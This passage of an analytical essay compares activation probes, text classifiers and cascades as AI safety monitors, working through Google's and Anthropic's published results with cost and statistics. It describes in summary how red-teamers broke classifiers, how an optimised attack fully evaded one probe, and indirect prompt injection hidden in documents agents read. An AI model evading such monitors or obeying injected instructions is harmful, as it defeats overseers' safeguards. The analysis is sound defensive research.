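| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 |
| Selected probe, scored by highest token | 2.50 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 22.0 |
| Selected probe | 2.64 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71 | 0.7 | 25.5 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |

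In the table, Flash and Pro both have lower errors than the probe in the third row, although the paper's text, including its fourth version, says that this probe outperforms all the language models. With the lower weight on misses that the researchers used at first, two other probes beat every language model, but this one is still slightly worse than Pro.

The weighted errors match the individual error rates only if each of the five sets of attacks has a weight of 2, but the paper gives the weight as 5. With a weight of 5, Flash's weighted error would be about 3.1% and the selected probe's about 4.2%. The probe in the third row would then have a lower weighted error than Pro, but still a higher one than Flash.

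A lab deciding whether to replace Flash should still look at the separate columns. The selected probe misses as many short attacks as Flash but raises more than twice as many false alarms on ordinary prompts, about 4,000 more per million. Reviewing these at $5 each, as in the earlier example, would cost $20,000, while dropping a text classifier that costs one cent per prompt would save $10,000. The probe raises fewer false alarms on security questions, but if those made up 1% of traffic, this would offset only about 740 of the extra 4,000.

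The lab could use a stricter threshold, like the one that the first weighting produced. At that threshold, the same design flags slightly fewer ordinary prompts than Flash, but it misses 17% of short attacks, compared with 9% for Flash. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack of this kind and catching one is worth $5,000, the eight extra misses per million prompts cost $40,000. On these assumptions, the probe isn't a good replacement for Flash at either threshold. It would be a good replacement for Flash Lite, which raises as many false alarms on ordinary short prompts and misses more attacks of all three kinds in the table.

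### Testing that a probe is not meaningfully worse

If a lab finds no significant difference between its probe and its text classifier, the two may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Medical researchers face the same problem when a new drug is cheaper or safer than the standard one and they need to show that it works about as well. They use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. They conclude that the new drug is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that margin.

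For monitors, the lab runs both on the same harmful exchanges, with thresholds that give equal false positive rates. Let $b$ be the number that only the text classifier catches, $c$ the number that only the probe catches, and $n$ the total. The difference in recall and its standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{c-b}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

If a lab tests both monitors on 1,000 harmful exchanges, and 60 are caught only by the text classifier and 45 only by the probe, the probe's recall is 1.5 percentage points lower. The 95% interval runs from 3.5 points lower to 0.5 points higher, so the probe passes if the lab will accept a loss of 5 points but fails if it will accept only 3. With 100 exchanges, 6 caught only by the text classifier and 4 only by the probe, the interval runs from 8 points lower to 4 points higher. Neither difference is statistically significant,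 but in the smaller test the lab could be losing 8 points of recall without knowing it.

The money saved gives a natural margin. If the probe saves $s$ per exchange, the base rate is $\pi$ and a catch is worth $B$, the lab breaks even on a loss of recall of

$$\delta = \frac{s}{\pi B}$$

With a saving of one cent, a base rate of one in 10,000 and a value of $5,000 per catch, the margin is 2 percentage points. If the two monitors disagree on 10% of harmful exchanges and are in fact equally good, the lab needs about 2,000 harmful exchanges for an 80% chance of passing the test. If the text classifier costs only a tenth of a cent, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points and the lab needs about 200,000, more than it could realistically collect for most kinds of harm. Replacing the text classifier is therefore harder to justify when it is cheap, and also when the harm is severe, because a larger $B$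 shrinks the margin too.

Extra false alarms can also cancel the saving from a probe. If each false alarm costs $5 and recall doesn't fall, a saving of one cent per prompt covers an increase of at most 0.2 percentage points in the false positive rate. In Google's test, the rate rose by about twice that on ordinary short prompts.

The Google results also show how wide the intervals can be. An approximate calculation, using the published error rates and the sample sizes they imply, gives the selected probe a weighted error between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points above Flash's. A gap of 1.1 points would be more than half of Flash's error. Almost two-thirds of the statistical uncertainty comes from 812 long harmless prompts, of which Flash flagged six and the probe ten. A paired analysis would probably give a narrower interval, since both monitors scored the same prompts, but the approximate calculation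 also leaves out random variation in probe training.

An average can hide very poor results on one kind of input. The simple linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks, which is comparable to Pro's 16%, but it missed nearly all the attacks in long prompts. The lab should therefore set a margin for each important kind of harm and each prompt length, and it shouldn't replace the text classifier in any category where the probe fails to meet the margin.

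### Cascades

A cascade keeps the text classifier but shows it less. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate its cost as

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ the cost of the second, and $f$ the share of harmless traffic that the first stage escalates. They ignore harmful traffic because there is so little of it. With a probe as the first stage, $c_1$ is almost zero and the cost depends on $f$. If the probe escalates 5% of traffic, the lab saves at most 95% of the text classifier's cost, and no cheaper probe can improve on that.

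The first stage of a cascade adds more to the total cost when it is a language model. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two text classifiers in which the first cost a third as much per input as the second and escalated about a tenth of the traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of the total cost. Using a probe instead removes nearly all of that cost, which is why Anthropic's production cascade starts with one.

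How small $f$ can be depends on how good the probe is. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread, as in the earlier examples, it has to escalate these shares of harmless traffic:

| Probe's AUC | To escalate 95% of harmful exchanges | To escalate 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 10% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% |

A probe with an AUC of 0.90 is a poor filter. If it had to escalate 99% of harmful exchanges to the text classifier, it would save only 30% of the classifier's cost, even if the probe were free.

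This may be why McKenzie and colleagues report that their cascades still cost a third to a half as much as the text classifiers they match, even though their probe is a million times cheaper than a text classifier. They trained the probe on about 8,000 synthetic examples to detect high-stakes conversations, and its mean AUC on six other datasets was 0.916. Their cascade sends the cases with middling probe scores to a language model and averages the two scores. A cascade that sent 40% of the cases to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did as well as that model did alone on all of them. No cascade beat the best text monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. It is unclear how far the probe alone was behind Llama, because one appendix gives Llama's mean AUC as 0.929 and another gives it as 0.970.

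Routing the cases closest to the median score makes sense on McKenzie and colleagues' balanced test sets but wouldn't suit live traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is plainly harmless, and the doubtful ones score near the top of the range. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend the rule for deployment.

Anthropic's results were better. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the retrained layer or one of the cheap probes as a first stage, followed by a classifier as large as the guarded model. This cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer was usually the better filter, but the probe did better when the budget was below 5% of the cost of running the large classifier on all traffic. With a 5% budget, a lab could escalate only 0.75% of its traffic if it used the retrained layer, at an illustrative cost of 4.25%,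 compared with 4.9% if it used a probe costing 0.1%.

Google's cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and Flash classifies the rest. To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to Flash. They then use the probe alone for more and more prompts, working inward from both ends of its score range and always choosing the end that adds less error per Flash call avoided. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

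They report that a cascade of this kind had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The version with the lowest error sent 8% of cases to Flash, though an appendix puts that share at about 3%. If all prompts were equally long, sending 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for everything, so the one-fiftieth figure must refer to a cheaper version or depend on which prompts Flash received. The share sent to Flash could be quite different on live traffic, since more than a third of the test cases were attacks.

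There is strong evidence that the cascade is much cheaper than Flash, but only weak evidence that it is more accurate. Their error bars overlap and measure different things. Flash's bar reflects the limited number of test prompts, the probe's reflects how much the result would change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best, and the cascade's combines the two. The researchers also traced the cost curve on the test data itself, which slightly favours the cascade.

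### What the first stage lets through

When the probe passes an exchange as harmless, the text classifier never reads it. A cascade's recall is therefore a product, if every flag needs the text classifier's agreement:

$$R_{\text{cascade}} = P(\text{escalated} \mid \text{harmful}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmful, escalated})$$

If the probe escalates 95 of 100 harmful exchanges, the cascade can't catch more than 95, even with a perfect text classifier behind it. Catching any of the other five requires lowering the probe's threshold or using a better probe.

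The probe reduces the number caught only when it lets through something the text classifier would have caught. Suppose the text classifier alone would catch 80 of the 100. The cascade still catches 80 if the classifier would also have missed the five that the probe lets through, but 75 if it would have caught all five.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade can nevertheless do slightly better than its second stage alone. They think this happens because the two stages make different mistakes. With a low enough threshold, the first stage removes many of the text classifier's false alarms and very few of its correct detections. The lab can then lower the text classifier's threshold and catch more at the same false positive rate. But they measured this on a fixed set of prompts and hadn't tested any of their monitors against people trying to evade them. They warn that the gain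 may not hold against attackers, because the stronger text classifier never checks a prompt that gets a low score from the probe.

Before deploying a cascade, a lab should measure the share of the text classifier's catches that the probe would fail to escalate. If the probe escalates all 300 catches in a test set, the lab can be 95% confident that the cascade would lose less than 1% of the classifier's catches. If the probe fails to escalate three of the 300, the loss could be as high as about 2.6%. The lab can compare this figure with its margin, as it would for a replacement.

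Finding the probe's misses in live traffic is harder. A lab might send a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe passes to the text classifier, which adds about 1% of the cost of running that classifier on everything. But if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the probe misses 5% of those, a million exchanges contain only five misses. The sample would catch about one miss per 20 million exchanges. The lab will find more if it samples most heavily just below the threshold, but it still needs to sample some of the lowest-scoring exchanges, because those would include attacks by anyone who had learned to fool the probe.

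## Combining a probe with a text classifier

A probe added to a text classifier is meant to improve detection as well as save money. The fullest public evidence on this role comes from Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described in January 2026. The system guards Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

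### Training the probe

The probe is linear and reads every layer of the guarded model, which was Claude Sonnet 4 in the main experiments. It must produce a score at every token so that the system can stop an answer midway. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and many harmful exchanges begin innocently. If training penalised every low score in a harmful exchange, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings.

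Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first average the probe's log-odds (its raw score, before the sigmoid function) over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. Calling this average $\bar z_t$ at token $t$, they then give each position a weight in the training loss of

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

A position with an average of 3 therefore counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The innocent opening of a harmful exchange has little effect on training, while the worst false alarm in a harmless exchange has the most, which makes sense for a system that cuts off the answer at the first alarm. Using both steps worked better than using either alone. The resulting probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks in the researchers' test, and probes that read fewer layers let through more.

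The probe was trained on labels from a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which gave each exchange a probability of harm. Training on the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well, so any benefit from adding the probe probably doesn't come from better labels.

### Averaging the scores

The researchers combine the probe with a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Sonnet, by taking a weighted average of the two log-odds:

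$$z = \alpha z_{\text{probe}} + (1-\alpha) z_{\text{classifier}}$$

With equal weights, a probe log-odds score of 3 and a classifier log-odds score of −1 average to 1, or a probability of 73%. A strong score from one monitor can thus outweigh a weak opposing score from the other, which an OR or AND rule doesn't allow.

The ideal combination ranks exchanges by their probability of harm given both scores, as *Combining several screening tests* proves for medical markers. A weighted average can produce this ranking if the scores are normally distributed, with the same spread and correlation in both classes. For scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the best weights are then

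$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \frac{d_p - \rho d_c}{d_c - \rho d_p}$$

where $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the separations of the probe and the classifier, and $\rho$ is their correlation within each class. If the monitors are equally good, equal weights are best whatever the correlation. For the earlier example of a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 and a probe with 0.90, correlated at 0.5, the best weights are about 69% and 31%, and equal weights would lose nearly half of the gain in separation.

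A weighted average of the two scores works less well when their spread or correlation differs between the classes, as *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* found for a stomach test. A lab can check for this by fitting a more flexible model to the two scores and comparing it with the weighted average on fresh data.

### The test on 7,000 exchanges

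For the main test, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. They set every monitor to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and counted the harmful answers each one missed. Matching the flag rates makes this comparison much fairer than most.

The probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku text classifier and better than a text classifier about a third that size. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier missed substantially fewer attacks than either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers took more compute but brought only a modest gain. The paper charts these results without giving their values, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

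The researchers chose the weight $\alpha$ for each pair on the same exchanges they used to report the result. Since $\alpha$ can be 0 or 1, the best weighted average on those exchanges can't do worse than the better monitor alone, and chance will usually make it look a little better. But equal weights, which a lab could have chosen in advance, did nearly as well, so the tuning probably explains little of the gain.

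The choice of attacks is a bigger worry. The earlier systems had no probe, so the red-teamers who wrote these exchanges were probably trying to get past text classifiers. That would make the text classifiers look worse, and the probe look better, than they would against attackers who didn't know what they faced.

There is also less evidence than the number of exchanges suggests. A failure rate of 1.4% is only about 100 of 7,000 exchanges, and one red-teamer may have produced many of those 100 with the same method. A confidence interval should account for this by resampling red-teamers, each with all their exchanges, instead of single exchanges. The paper doesn't report how many red-teamers there were.

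Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, but they don't report the rate for the combined monitor. Some of its extra catches could come with more false alarms for chemists and biologists, even though the flag rate is the same on WildChat, which consists mostly of ordinary conversations.

### How much a low correlation proves

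To explain the gain, Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly the monitors ranked the red-team exchanges. The two text classifiers' rankings correlated more with each other than the probe's ranking did with the Haiku classifier's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, describes the probe and the classifier as complementary.

Text-reading models may share many errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) combined several language models to detect false statements by chatbots, and no combination beat the best single model. The paper suggests this happened because the models' errors were correlated.

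Even a small correlation matters when monitors rarely miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a standard formula for two monitors that each block whatever they flag. If they miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, and $\phi$ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \phi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Two monitors that each miss 2% of attacks would both miss 0.04% of attacks if their misses were independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.1, that figure would rise to 0.24%, and at 0.5 it would be 1.02%. Correlation also reduces the benefit of combining medical tests. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* models a panel of 40 weak markers that together catch at least 99% of cancers if the markers are independent, but only 84% if their average correlation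 is 0.15.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a monitor adds anything. Random numbers are uncorrelated with a text classifier's scores, but they are useless. By the two-score formula given earlier, a monitor with an AUC of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.21 would add nothing to a text classifier with an AUC of 0.95. A second text classifier, also with an AUC of 0.95, would raise the AUC to 0.963 even with a correlation of 0.7. *Combinations of immuno-checkpoint inhibitors predictive biomarkers only marginally improve their individual accuracy* reports an example from cancer treatment, in which the combinations tested included uncorrelated markers.

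In Anthropic's test, the probe was a better monitor than the smaller text classifier, so the two pairs differed in strength as well as correlation. The next table separates the two effects for a hypothetical text classifier with an AUC of 0.95, which catches 22% of harmful exchanges at a 0.1% false positive rate. It shows the recall after adding a second monitor, assuming normally distributed scores and the best weights for combining them.

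| Second monitor's AUC | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 23% | 28% |
| 0.945 | 25% | 33% |

With these numbers, the lower correlation matters more than strength, though both matter. *Cross-View Neuroimage Pattern Analysis in Alzheimer's Disease Staging* found that the accuracy of a pair of brain-scan measures depended strongly on the accuracy of each measure, especially the better one. To show that activations add something that text doesn't, Anthropic would have to compare the probe with an equally strong second text classifier.

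The correlations are also hard to interpret. In many red-team exchanges the guarded model refuses, and any good monitor gives those exchanges a low score, so two monitors can agree because both are right. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a strong effect of this kind when they tested seven safeguards, including two probes and a separate guard model, on 100 harmful requests. Some requests were much easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was used. Among pairs that excluded the guard model, the average correlation between failures was 0.585, but it fell to 0.171 after they adjusted for how easily the unprotected model answered each request.

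The guard model blocked almost everything, which left so little variation in its decisions that its correlations with the other safeguards were all between 0.01 and 0.11. These low correlations are therefore weak evidence that it detects different things from the other safeguards.

Anthropic could avoid the first problem by calculating the correlation only among exchanges with harmful answers. It should also calculate the correlation among harmless exchanges, which cause the false alarms. If the two monitors give high scores to different harmless exchanges, averaging lowers those scores, which allows a lower threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report the correlation only for red-team exchanges.

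### The production system and its cost

In the production system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier scores the exchange too, and the verdict depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Those weights don't show which monitor has more influence, because they apply to unscaled log-odds. If the probe's scores varied twice as widely as the classifier's, the probe would have about 2.4 times as much influence as the classifier.

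For traffic that scores below the threshold, only the probe's score is used. In a shadow deployment in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so combining the scores could help only on that 5.5%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, with compute relative to the oldest:

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on live traffic | Red-team attempts | Serious vulnerabilities |
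|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The cascade of two text classifiers is a strong baseline. In an earlier abstract, Cunningham and colleagues present it as the production-grade system and probes as an extra.

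A short calculation confirms the almost eightfold saving in compute. The text cascade's second stage used 23% of the cascade's compute, or 6.4 units, and read about a tenth of the traffic. Running it on all traffic would therefore take about 64 units. With a probe as the first stage, it reads only 5.5% of traffic, which takes about 3.5 units and matches the published figure. Of the 24 units saved, about 21 come from replacing the first text classifier with a probe, and the other three come from sending less traffic to the second stage.

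Anthropic estimates that the new system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. Scaling from that figure, the text cascade would use about 8%, so the probe saves about 7% of serving compute. The evidence for a large saving is strong because it comes mostly from arithmetic and an escalation rate measured over a month of real traffic.

The new system also refused 140 more exchanges per million. If serving an exchange costs one cent, the compute saved is worth $700 per million exchanges, or $5 for each extra refusal. Whether that saving justifies the extra refusals depends on how much a refusal harms the user. The two rates come from different periods, so the probe may not have caused the increase. Some of the extra refusals were presumably correct.

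### One vulnerability against five

Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the new system (0.005 per thousand) and five in 569,000 attempts on the text cascade (0.009 per thousand). A serious vulnerability is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues describe the new system's rate as the lowest of any system they evaluated.

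Suppose that the two systems were in fact equally secure. Each of the six vulnerabilities would then have had a chance of 198/767, or 25.8%, of turning up in the new system. The probability that at most one did is

$$0.742^6 + 6 \times 0.258 \times 0.742^5 = 0.167 + 0.348 = 0.51$$

Two equally secure systems would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rates runs from about one-eightieth to five, so the new system could be far more secure than the old one or several times less secure. Even in the comparison with the oldest system, which had 13 vulnerabilities, equally secure systems would produce a result at least this favourable 15% of the time.

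If the true rates equaled the measured rates, Anthropic would need about eight million attempts on each system to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the systems. At the pace of the latest red-teaming, which took 1,736 hours, that many attempts would take about 70,000 hours per system.

The time attackers needed also doesn't show that the new system is harder to break. Cunningham and colleagues point out that its quickest successful attack took 30 hours, longer than the quickest on any other system. But it had only one successful attack, and the quickest of five will usually be faster than a single one. If attack times follow an exponential distribution with the text cascade's average of 33 hours, the quickest of five would take under seven hours on average, while a single attack would take 33, close to the 30 observed.

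The systems also differed in ways unrelated to the probe. The text cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, while the new system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new system also refused 39% more live traffic, and a stricter threshold could reduce vulnerabilities without any probe. The monitor also affects the number of attempts counted, because Anthropic included only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter monitor puts more people above 5%, which adds attempts and can lower the measured rate.

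The case for better detection therefore depends on the 7,000 exchanges. They suggest that adding the probe brings a real gain over the Haiku classifier alone, at least against attacks written before the probe existed. They don't show how large the gain is in production, or whether a second text classifier of equal strength would have helped as much.

### The missing ablation

Anthropic could measure what the probe adds to detection with an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. The probe would still choose the 5.5% of exchanges that the classifier reads, but its weight in the final score would be zero, so the classifier alone would decide those exchanges. The lab would then reset the threshold so that both versions refused the same share of harmless traffic, including scientific questions, and run them on the same new set of attacks. Both versions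 would use the same amount of compute, so the comparison would show only the difference in detection. If the lab had stored both scores for each exchange, it wouldn't have to run the models again.

Comparing the two versions depends on the harmful exchanges that only one of them catches. If the version with the probe's score catches 40 of these and the other version catches the remaining 20, the difference is significant at about the 1% level, provided the exchanges are independent.

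A third version should replace the probe's score with that of a second text classifier as strong as the first. Running this classifier on 5.5% of traffic would add about 3.5 units of compute, for a total of 7, a quarter of what the text cascade used. If this version caught clearly more than the one with the probe, the lab might well accept the extra compute, especially as the harms are so severe.

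Tests on stored attacks can't show how well a probe works once people try to fool it. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are less encouraging. On the small open model Vicuna-7B, their better probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93, but blocked none of 100 prompts that an automated attacker had optimised against it. The guard model blocked 96%. On another open model, Llama 2, the same kind of probe blocked 49%. These are old models and simple probes, so the results may not carry over to Claude.

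Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning red-teamers to the three versions without telling them which one they have. Serious vulnerabilities are too rare to compare across versions, so the lab should count how often red-teamers get a harmful answer to a single question.

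## How a weak text baseline makes a probe look useful

A probe's added value is the difference in performance between a text classifier with the probe and the same classifier without it, so it is larger when the classifier is weak. The earlier example probe, with an AUC of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.5, added only 0.008 to the AUC of a text classifier that scored 0.95. It would add 0.17 to one that scored 0.73.

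Heart researchers have produced this effect with the Framingham risk score, which estimates heart-disease risk from age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other risk factors. Pang, Pilkington and colleagues (2018), in *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers*, reviewed 35 studies, covering 206,663 patients, that added a heart-scan measure to the score. At most five of the studies used the score as published. Fourteen used a patient's history of high blood fats as a predictor instead of the measured levels used in the original score.

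In comparisons that heavily altered the score, the baseline had a median AUC of 0.64 and the scan added a median of 0.07. In those with minor alterations, the baseline had a median AUC of 0.70 and the scan added 0.05. With the scan included, both groups of models performed about equally well (0.74 and 0.76), so the larger gain came mostly from the weaker baseline.

Across 76 comparisons, probes tended to add less when the text baseline was better (rank correlation −0.46). Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because a baseline that scores low by chance inflates the gain. A lab that tests its probe against a single text monitor can overestimate the probe's value for the same reason.

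### A ladder of text baselines

No text monitor is as standard as the Framingham score, so researchers choose their own baselines. These range from a character count to a language model as large as the one it monitors.

| Text baseline | What a probe's gain over it shows | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | The probe detects more than long prompts | Telltale words or phrasing |
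| Word counts | It uses more than vocabulary | A general knowledge of language, which any language model has |
| Fine-tuned small language model | It beats a cheap, trained text classifier | The small model's limited ability, or too little training |
| Prompted strong language model | It beats what a lab could set up without labels | The probe's labelled examples, or a poor prompt |
| Fine-tuned model as large as the guarded one | It probably finds something that text classifiers struggle to learn | Chance, or flaws in the classifier's training |

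A word-count classifier learns one weight per word and adds up the weights of the words in a text, usually giving rare words more influence. It learns only from its training examples. A probe has a large advantage because it uses the activations of the guarded model, which has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. A text classifier built on a language model has the same kind of advantage, so a probe's gain over word counts is weak evidence that reading activations is worthwhile.

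A baseline higher on the ladder can be weaker than one below it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, along three dimensions. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for a word-count classifier and 68% for Llama itself when prompted with four examples. The word-count classifier presumably beat the prompted model because it had learned from far more labelled examples. A researcher who compared the probe only with the prompted model would have reported a gain of 26 percentage points instead of 11.

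A probe can be worth deploying even if it performs worse than the largest text classifier, because running a classifier that large on all traffic would roughly double the computing bill. The comparison with that classifier matters mainly to a lab that wants to know whether activations offer something that text doesn't.

### What word counts can do

Word counts do well on many safety tests because the harmful and harmless examples use different vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that in many public safety datasets the words alone reveal the label, so probes score almost perfectly after only a few labelled examples. *ObserverBench* (2026) dropped a test of unsafe technical help after word counts and a linear probe both solved it.

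In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect when a model gives in to a user who disputes its answer. For each of two models, they used 1,000 conversations about facts and 1,000 about opinions, half of them sycophantic. On Gemma-3-12B, the probes had AUCs of 0.98 for facts and 0.93 for opinions, compared with 0.97 and 0.91 for a baseline that used word counts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.91 and 0.92, and the baseline scored 0.88 and 0.84.

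The words are a fairly obvious cue, since the sycophantic replies include phrases like "You're right to push back." Each test split held about 100 conversations, so a single AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Baez and colleagues averaged over five splits, but the two gaps for Gemma could still easily be due to chance, while the gap of 0.08 for Llama's opinions probably isn't.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied which cues probes use. Their probes, which mostly read the last token at the last layer, were at least 98% accurate on data like their training data. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases mostly had an accuracy above 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping the phrasing, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes on three models still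 flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17%.

The probes had evidently learned phrasing, but their training data invited it, because it paired harmful questions with general instructions written in another style.

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that probes for malicious intent fell even further, from an AUC of 1.0 to below 0.10, after the researchers removed telltale words. A probe that had only lost its cue would rank prompts at random and score 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 means harmless prompts outscored malicious ones more than nine times in ten, so reversing the scores would have given an AUC above 0.90. The probes clearly depended on those words, but the activations still separated the two groups well.

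### The same words in both classes

Counting words is much less useful on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, because safe and unsafe prompts can share words, such as "kill" in questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then tested the probes and several text classifiers on types of prompt left out of their training data.

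Prompt length had an AUC of 0.508, close to guessing. A text classifier using single words reached 0.679, and the best one, which counts sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931, a large gain. However, a text classifier can't learn much about language from 450 prompts, and Tsatsos didn't test one built on a language model.

The probes' gain over the text classifier shrank on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, where the classifier scored 0.640 and the four probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of 655 toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they flagged 29% to 42% of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

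A probe's performance on XSTest depends heavily on its training data. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Tsatsos's probes, which were trained on other types of XSTest prompts, ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones fairly well.

### Matched pairs

A stricter test compares each harmful example with a harmless copy that is otherwise the same. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, built such pairs for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read. They ran each of six open models about 23,000 times through simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks.

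The usual test compares the moment after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. Kale and Vishwanath gave a classifier seven numbers about each moment, such as the number of earlier messages and the length of the latest document. The classifier reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 without reading the text, while standard probes reached 0.97 to 1.00.

When the researchers then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the injection, the AUC of the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. In applications included in their training data, the standard probes had a median AUC of 0.87, but at the default threshold they flagged 80% of the clean twins. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection. Adding clean twins and such notices to the training data cut these false alarm rates to 17% and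 11% and raised the AUC to 0.98.

The same training data also helped a word-count classifier that read only the latest document. These are the medians over the six models:

| | Retrained probe | Retrained word counts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC against clean twins, familiar applications | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| AUC against clean twins, new applications | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| AUC for attacks without special formatting, new applications | 0.85 | 0.78 |
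| Successful attacks caught in new applications, threshold set on the training applications | 82% | 38% |
| The same, threshold set on the new application's own traffic | 74% | 87% |

Both thresholds flag 1% of normal documents in the applications used to set them. The probe's biggest advantage disappears when a lab sets the threshold on the new application's traffic, which requires no attack examples. But the benchmark favors word counts, because the main attacks use the same template in every application, and real attackers can change their wording. The probe did better than word counts in new applications on attacks without the template. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test a trained language model as a detector, so it's unclear whether the probe would keep that lead over one.

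Wu and Wei built six much larger collections of pairs, with up to a million labelled examples each. One pair matches a question about which home printer makes passable banknotes with a harmless question about stage money. When a word kept appearing on only one side, they used it on the other side in later pairs. Probes trained on a million labelled true and false statements reached an AUC of 0.82 on a model with half a billion parameters and 0.94 on one with 72 billion. Probes can therefore learn more than vocabulary, at least when the model is large or the labels are plentiful. These results don't show whether a text classifier trained on the same labels could do as well, and a language model given the pairs might classify many of them easily.

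*Structured but Silent* also tests a stronger baseline than word counts, a classifier that uses a small language model's numerical summary of each request. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, that classifier got 37% completely right and word counts got 39%, while probes on two models got 60% and 62%. The probes' lead over word counts was more than twice as large as on the easier test, so the easier test had hidden most of their advantage.

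### Baselines that read less than the probe

A text baseline can also be weak because it is given too little text. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Before the model reasoned in writing, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for word counts from the prompt. After the reasoning, which those word counts don't cover, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

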